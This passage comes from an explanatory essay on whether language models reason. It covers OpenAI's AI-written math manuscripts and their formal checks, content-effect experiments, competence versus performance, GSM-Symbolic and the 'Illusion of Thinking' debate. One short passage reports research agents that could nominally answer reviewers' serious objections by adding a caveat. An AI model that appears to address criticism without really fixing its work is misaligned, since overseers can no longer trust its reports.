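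Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, a model has sustained an extremely long valid argument, but the formal check covers the Lean proof, not the written one.

A formally checked proof can also establish a weaker theorem than the one announced. In October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. After the Lean code became public, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes as a solution. Woit is a fierce critic of hype in physics and his tone is hostile,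 but his objection is to what the theorem states, so a correct Lean proof doesn't answer it.

### The 722 manuscripts

The largest body of evidence came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which fall into 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants it to publish the thousands of failures too.

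People seem to have helped little with most of the proofs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a report that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The exceptions include a result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited that manuscript for readability.

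By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest are written arguments that somebody has to read. Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, claims and hypotheses. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but this is only a lower limit on the error rate because hardly anyone had read the rest.

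Other mathematicians complained about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The original authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study had the same trouble with the agents' papers. A chain of valid steps that experts can't follow may still be a proof, but it doesn't show readers why the conclusion holds, which is another purpose of argument.

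Opinions of the results themselves are mostly higher. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the zeta result would earn a human an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was less impressed. He looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven interesting and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

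### Checkers, outlines and second tries

A reliable checker lets a model succeed overall even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, at least one of twenty will succeed with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

and the checker picks out the good one. Without a checker, the mathematician gets twenty manuscripts, of which two on average are right. The editors of the Guardian essay did the picking by taste, and Re3 did it with other models' rankings, so in both cases a bad argument that read well could get through.

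OpenAI's October release relied less on repeated attempts than this example does, if most results really came from one prompt each. OpenAI selected mainly among problems rather than among repeated attempts, so the release can show that a model sometimes sustains a very long argument on its own, but not how often it does so on a problem someone else chose.

A checker also helps while the model is working. When Lean rejects a proof, it identifies the step that failed, and a repaired step either passes or doesn't. Failing tests do much the same for the software tasks behind METR's time horizons, and recent models have been trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The research agents instead got reviews that listed serious objections among many minor ones, and they treated them all as about equally important. They could nominally answer an objection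 by adding a caveat, and no program prevented them from continuing until they had a better experiment.

Models may be able to argue well even where no program checks them. More than half of OpenAI's results had no Lean proof, and Sutherland still expects most of those to hold up or be repairable. The research agents also ran on a different model from the one that produced the mathematics, which may explain some of the gap between their results. But a mathematical problem states exactly what would count as an answer, and a stronger model doesn't bring that advantage to other subjects. The agent that gave up after six signals had to decide for itself how much evidence would be enough, as does a writer weighing fumes against full buses.

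## What do the failures show about whether the models reason?

Some readers concluded from GPT-3's contradictions that it did not reason. Written out in steps, their argument goes like this:

- (1) Anything that reasons keeps track of its commitments.
- (2) GPT-3 did not keep track of its commitments.
- (3) So GPT-3 did not reason. *Depends on (1) and (2) together.*

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks GPT-3 reasoned has to reject a premise. Premise (1) sets a standard that people may not meet either. Premise (2) is about what GPT-3 could do, but the evidence for it is what GPT-3 wrote on particular occasions. A weaker version of either premise is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion.

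### People let content sway their logic

Many people accept this invalid argument: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept an argument with the same logic if "are professors" replaces "write essays". Psychologists call this a content effect.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in language models. They wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to people and to five models: Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. They didn't test the original GPT-3.

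The first task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" with the option that follows logically, even though it is false. The second was to judge whether arguments like the one about students are valid. The third was the Wason selection task, which tests whether people know how to check a rule. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Four cards, each standing for one person, show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The cards to turn over are "beer" and "16", because only they could reveal a violation. Most people find the task much harder when the rule is arbitrary, such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Even academic mathematicians get fewer than half of such problems right.

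| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence | Accurate, with no clear content effect | Accurate, with no clear content effect |
| Judge the argument | Moderately accurate, and biased towards believable conclusions | Much the same, though two models went mostly by content |
| Choose the cards | No better than chance overall; the slowest 15% did better, but only with realistic rules | Mostly more accurate than people, and generally better with realistic rules |

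The models were also more confident on sentences and arguments that people answered quickly. But on the card task, models and people made different mistakes. People tended to pick the two cards the rule mentions, or two cards that concern the same half of the rule. Models did this less often but more often picked a card the rule doesn't apply to, such as "soda". Although this difference partly depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers, it is still a reason not to infer from similar accuracy that people and models solve the problems in the same way.

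If content effects proved that a system doesn't reason, they would prove the same about people. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning comes in degrees and depends on content in both people and models. However, their experiments test single inferences, and someone who misjudges an argument about professors may still defend the same position for ten pages. People contradict themselves over longer stretches too, but few would change sides every few sentences, as Shannon Vallor complained GPT-3 did in its essay on AI consciousness.

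A modest version of (1) therefore still holds: a competent reasoner usually keeps its position for at least a page. A fair comparison with GPT-3 would require people to write an essay straight through, without notes or deletions. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation", and argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that it can distort comparisons between people and neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this might happen in tests of grammar, where critics excuse human slips but expect models to be nearly perfect.

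### What a model can do and what a test brings out

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that the distinction should also apply to machines. His main examples are image-recognition programs, but his argument is general.

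Psychologists who study infants rely on this distinction. Babies who drop their toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects floating in the air than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

The way someone tests a language model can also hide its knowledge. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses a grammar experiment by Hu and Frank. A researcher can ask a model which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The second method often produces better results, because the model doesn't have to understand a question about grammar. In the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, Amanda Askell raised the same possibility about GPT-3's poor scores on tests of whether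 one text follows from another. GPT-3 might have been able to do the task but not have understood the prompt.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence:

- **Extra demands of the task**, such as having to answer a question about grammar in order to show a grasp of grammar.
- **Too little computation.** One experimental model, which can run the same layers repeatedly, had to complete a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because one of the two is too big. After a few runs it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the right answer, "glow sticks".
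- **Interference from another process.** Small networks trained on a type of addition can develop a general method but still give wrong answers for a while, because memorised answers get in the way.

All three could have affected GPT-3's essays. The prompt may not have made clear that a single author was writing, GPT-3 had to choose a side before writing down any reasons, and a preference for common text may have outweighed what the essay had already established. Sampling could also have picked an unlikely token at a critical point.

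For Millière and Rathkopf, however, a demand counts as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Memory is independent of grammar, so a speaker who gets lost in a very long sentence may still know the rules. But keeping track of commitments partly consists in remembering them, so memory is not an auxiliary demand there. If GPT-3 contradicted a premise that had dropped out of its context window, the short window explains the failure but doesn't show that GPT-3 could keep track of the premise.

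### When the excuse stops working

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should count against a model. Let F be a failure, such as an essay that reverses its position. Then

odds of competence after F = odds before F × P(F | competent) / P(F | not competent)

Suppose a model that can't keep track of commitments reverses itself in 80% of essays, and one that can does so in 5%. A single reversal then cuts the odds of competence to a sixteenth of what they were. But if a vague prompt and unlucky sampling make even the competent model reverse itself in 60% of essays, the odds only fall to three quarters. (All these numbers are invented.)

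The claim that a model has a hidden competence becomes unfalsifiable if its defender says, for every test, that a competent model would have failed just as often as an incompetent one. No failure can then count against the model. To keep the claim testable, the defender has to name the obstacle that hides the competence and accept that the model should do better without it.

Firestone gives an example of such a test. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but the reason could be their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

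Firestone describes a similar case with machines, in which researchers trained image-recognition networks to tell whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, but the best network still did no better than chance after a million. The images were simple and there were only two possible answers, so it is hard to name an obstacle that could have hidden the ability. Firestone grants that some other test might still reveal it, but this result leaves far fewer alternative explanations for the failure.

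Researchers removed several obstacles for GPT-3, and some of its failures persisted. A better decoding rule greatly improved its paragraphs, and writing out intermediate steps greatly improved a later version's mathematics, so some early failures were poor evidence of what the model could do. But GPT-3 also failed to keep track of objects moved between boxes, even though the texts were short and the questions plain. The Re3 program improved GPT-3's stories by reminding it of the plot, so GPT-3 was not keeping track of the plot unaided. The evidence therefore supports a version of (2) limited to GPT-3 working alone. It was bad at keeping track of what a text had established, though probably less bad than its worst essays suggest.

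### Can a model have only part of reasoning?

Even if both premises were true as stated, (3) could mislead by suggesting that a system either reasons or doesn't. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two abilities that people usually have together. Formal linguistic competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are". Functional linguistic competence is being able to use language in the world, which requires logical reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

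The distinction comes from research on the brain. The areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences don't respond when people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. People who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can sometimes still play chess, do sums and reason about causes. The language areas also seem to process text only up to the level of the clause. Other areas put a story together, even when it is told without words.

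Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that a system that is good at language must be good at thinking, or that one that is bad at thinking must be bad at language. Readers may have made the first mistake when they took GPT-3's fluent essays for considered opinions. Mahowald and colleagues argue that models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. For example, models could identify "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English, but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax gets better, so does the semantics.

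On this view, GPT-3's contradictions were mainly failures to keep track of a situation. Keeping track is a separate ability from drawing a conclusion from two premises, which GPT-3 could sometimes do. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia might follow an argument on one page and contradict it an hour later, but few would say they can't reason at all.

The human brain isn't a reliable guide to how a neural network works, though, and Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without such divisions could in principle behave the same way. But some later evidence suggests a similar division inside language models. When Gurnee and colleagues removed certain representations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it still wrote fluently but could hardly answer two-step questions.

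This defence is limited, because an argument about cars and buses needs its premises to stay fixed from one sentence to the next. A system that lost its premises as often as Vallor describes might still draw single inferences, but it couldn't combine them into an argument. The failures are therefore better evidence that GPT-3 couldn't argue at length than that it couldn't reason at all.

### Right answers without reasoning

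A correct answer doesn't prove that a model reasoned either. Millière and Rathkopf compare a network that has learned a general method of addition with one that looks up memorised sums. Both might pass the same test, but only the first can solve new sums. Mahowald and colleagues point out that the problem is worse if the test questions were in the training text, and that outsiders often can't check because companies keep their training data secret.

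In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a test to detect this problem. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, the collection of school problems that includes the one about snowballs, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on all of them, but most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals.

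Small drops in score are hard to interpret because they can happen by chance. A model that has a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, will score between about 84 and 96 on most sets of 100 questions. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning required.

A second experiment produced much larger drops in accuracy. The researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell most for Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, by about 65 percentage points. It fell by about 17 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models.

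Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The subtraction suggests that a model has learned to use every number in a problem, but schoolchildren learn the same habit. When French researchers around 1980 told pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, most of them added up the animals. A mistake like this shows that someone has followed a familiar routine without checking whether it applies, and people who can reason do that too.

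The smaller drop for o1-preview suggests that models trained to reason at length are less vulnerable, though they aren't immune. The formally checked proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 are stronger evidence against memorisation as a general explanation. A model can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, although it may have combined familiar techniques, as mathematicians do.

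### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers at Apple later tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, rearranging stacks of blocks, and River Crossing, in which several pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules that restrict who may be together. The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

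On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving a model the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have the same fundamental limits as ordinary ones but reach them on harder puzzles.

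Within days, Alex Lawsen argued in a reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the results don't support claims about fundamental limits to reasoning. He credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and later said he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. But two of its objections still deserve an answer.

The first is that some puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a model would have scored zero even for correctly saying so. Those scores should not count, but the models had already failed at much smaller versions that can be solved.

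The second objection is that the models ran out of space. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, and the models had to list them all. The table is based on about ten tokens per move, and its last column shows how often a model would succeed if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
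| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, which is too few to list every move for 13 or more disks. But they already failed with about ten disks, where the full list would have fit easily, so the token limit explains only the failures on the largest puzzles.

The last column shows another possible explanation for the collapse. If a model has a small, constant error rate per move, adding a disk roughly squares its chance of success, so it goes from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding within a few disks. A sudden drop to zero therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has reached a limit to its reasoning. A person who knew the method perfectly would probably also slip at least once in a thousand moves.

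Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks. This shows that they had the method in some form and that carrying it out was the hard part. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so the models may have remembered the program.

Neither objection explains one of Shojaee and colleagues' findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The River Crossing puzzle is solvable, its solution is short enough for the model to write out, and a small chance of error on each move should matter less over 11 moves than over 31. The researchers suspect that the model had seen few River Crossing puzzles of that size in training. The *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* treats the same comparison as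 proof that solution length is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. River Crossing requires searching for moves that don't break a rule, whereas the Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed pattern. Both explanations may be right, and either would mean that these models had trouble when they had to find a method instead of applying a familiar one.

Meyerson and colleagues' million-move solution of the Tower of Hanoi shows that models can carry out the method. But a program kept track of the disks, so the result doesn't show that a model could keep track of a thousand moves by itself. Writing an essay is closer to that unaided task, because the writer has to keep track of earlier claims.

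### Vallor, Downes and Chalmers

In *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, Vallor treats the contradictions in GPT-3's essay as a sign that the model lacks understanding, which no single good essay could supply. She describes understanding as the lifelong, shared work of building and repairing the connections that hold people's picture of the world together. A person who writes about consciousness has to find a position that fits their other ideas and withstands other people's questions. GPT-3 produced its essay without doing any of this work.

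In the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, Vallor wrote that mechanisms other than those of animals could in principle produce understanding. But she thought nothing in GPT-3 was built to do so, and she predicted that the next, more powerful version would fail in the same ways.

That prediction makes part of her view testable. If a larger model with no lasting history could hold a position under months of questioning, either it performs the labour in some unexpected way or consistent argument doesn't require that labour. The long proofs of 2026 count somewhat against her, since a model has to stay consistent with thousands of earlier steps to write them. But the models that produced them differ from GPT-3 in more than size, since they also learned by reinforcement and write long chains of thought. A mathematical proof also doesn't have to hold up in a social world, which is what she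 thinks understanding is for. If she said that no behaviour could show that a model performs this labour, her claim would become a matter of definition.

The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes answered Vallor in *Understanding is not an act but a Labor* (2023). He accepts that understanding may be a labour but sees no reason in principle why an AI could not do it. GPT-3 had no memory of earlier conversations because its designers built it that way, and others had already made versions with such a memory. He compares Vallor's argument to saying that a book cannot learn, which is true but ignores the process that produced the book. GPT-3 is likewise the fixed result of a long training process.

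Downes is right that a lack of memory is not a permanent limit. Evidence that models with good memories still fail to revise and defend their views would count against him, and there is some. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, models kept relying on their first answers after new facts had made those answers wrong, even though the whole conversation was in their context. GPT-4o contradicted itself about an object even when the prompt named the object at every question. A model therefore has to use its earlier claims as well as store them. Neither experiment tested a model that learns from months of conversation, which would be a better test of Downes's claim.

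David Chalmers, in the same collection as Vallor's first piece, saw hints of general intelligence in GPT-3. He was impressed by its range, since it could write programs, play some chess and pick up new tasks from a few examples. It also did reasonably well, without any special training, on the kind of letter puzzles that Melanie Mitchell, his fellow student in Douglas Hofstadter's laboratory, had spent years writing a program to solve.

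Chalmers was willing to credit GPT-3 with a weak form of intelligence, "at least if intelligence is measured by behavioral response". He left open whether it understood anything, and expected that such models would force philosophers to split the concept of understanding into several. Contradictions in an essay do not undermine this view, because he already accepted that GPT-3's work was full of mistakes. Evidence that GPT-3's range came from memorised examples and disappeared when the tasks changed slightly would count against it. GPT-3's poorer results with a shuffled alphabet are some evidence of this, but it had also done well on new digit puzzles.

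### Should the mechanism decide?

Vallor and Chalmers both argue largely from what GPT-3 did. Others think outputs can't settle whether the models reason, because the same answer can come from a general method or from memory, and the same mistake from ignorance or from interference. A reader commenting on the philosophers' collection objected that several of them had called GPT-3 mindless without examining its internal representations. The reader wrote that critics had once dismissed image-recognition networks in the same way, but that neuroscientists who compared the networks' layers with the brain came to regard the networks as the best available models of how primates recognise objects.

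Millière and Rathkopf also think that looking inside a model is the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle is hiding its competence. They add that the mechanism doesn't have to resemble a human one. If a network adds numbers by a method no person would use, but that works for any numbers, it can add. On this view, the experiments in which changing Claude's internal "spider" to "ant" changed its answer from 8 legs to 6 are better evidence of reasoning than the correct answer alone.

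Studying a model's internal workings also has problems. Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge that researchers can find a pattern inside a network that contributes little to its behaviour, and may then read human thoughts into it. Firestone warns that limits on a system's input can mislead researchers whether they study its internal workings or its behaviour, and recommends studying both. Someone also has to decide which mechanisms count as reasoning, because measurements cannot settle that question.

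This approach can still be tested. If a model has a general mechanism for comparing a new sentence with earlier commitments, it should catch contradictions in texts unlike any it has seen, and disabling the mechanism should make it miss them. If researchers repeatedly found what looked like such a mechanism, but the models that had it contradicted themselves on new subjects as often as models without it, that would be evidence against using mechanisms to decide whether models reason.
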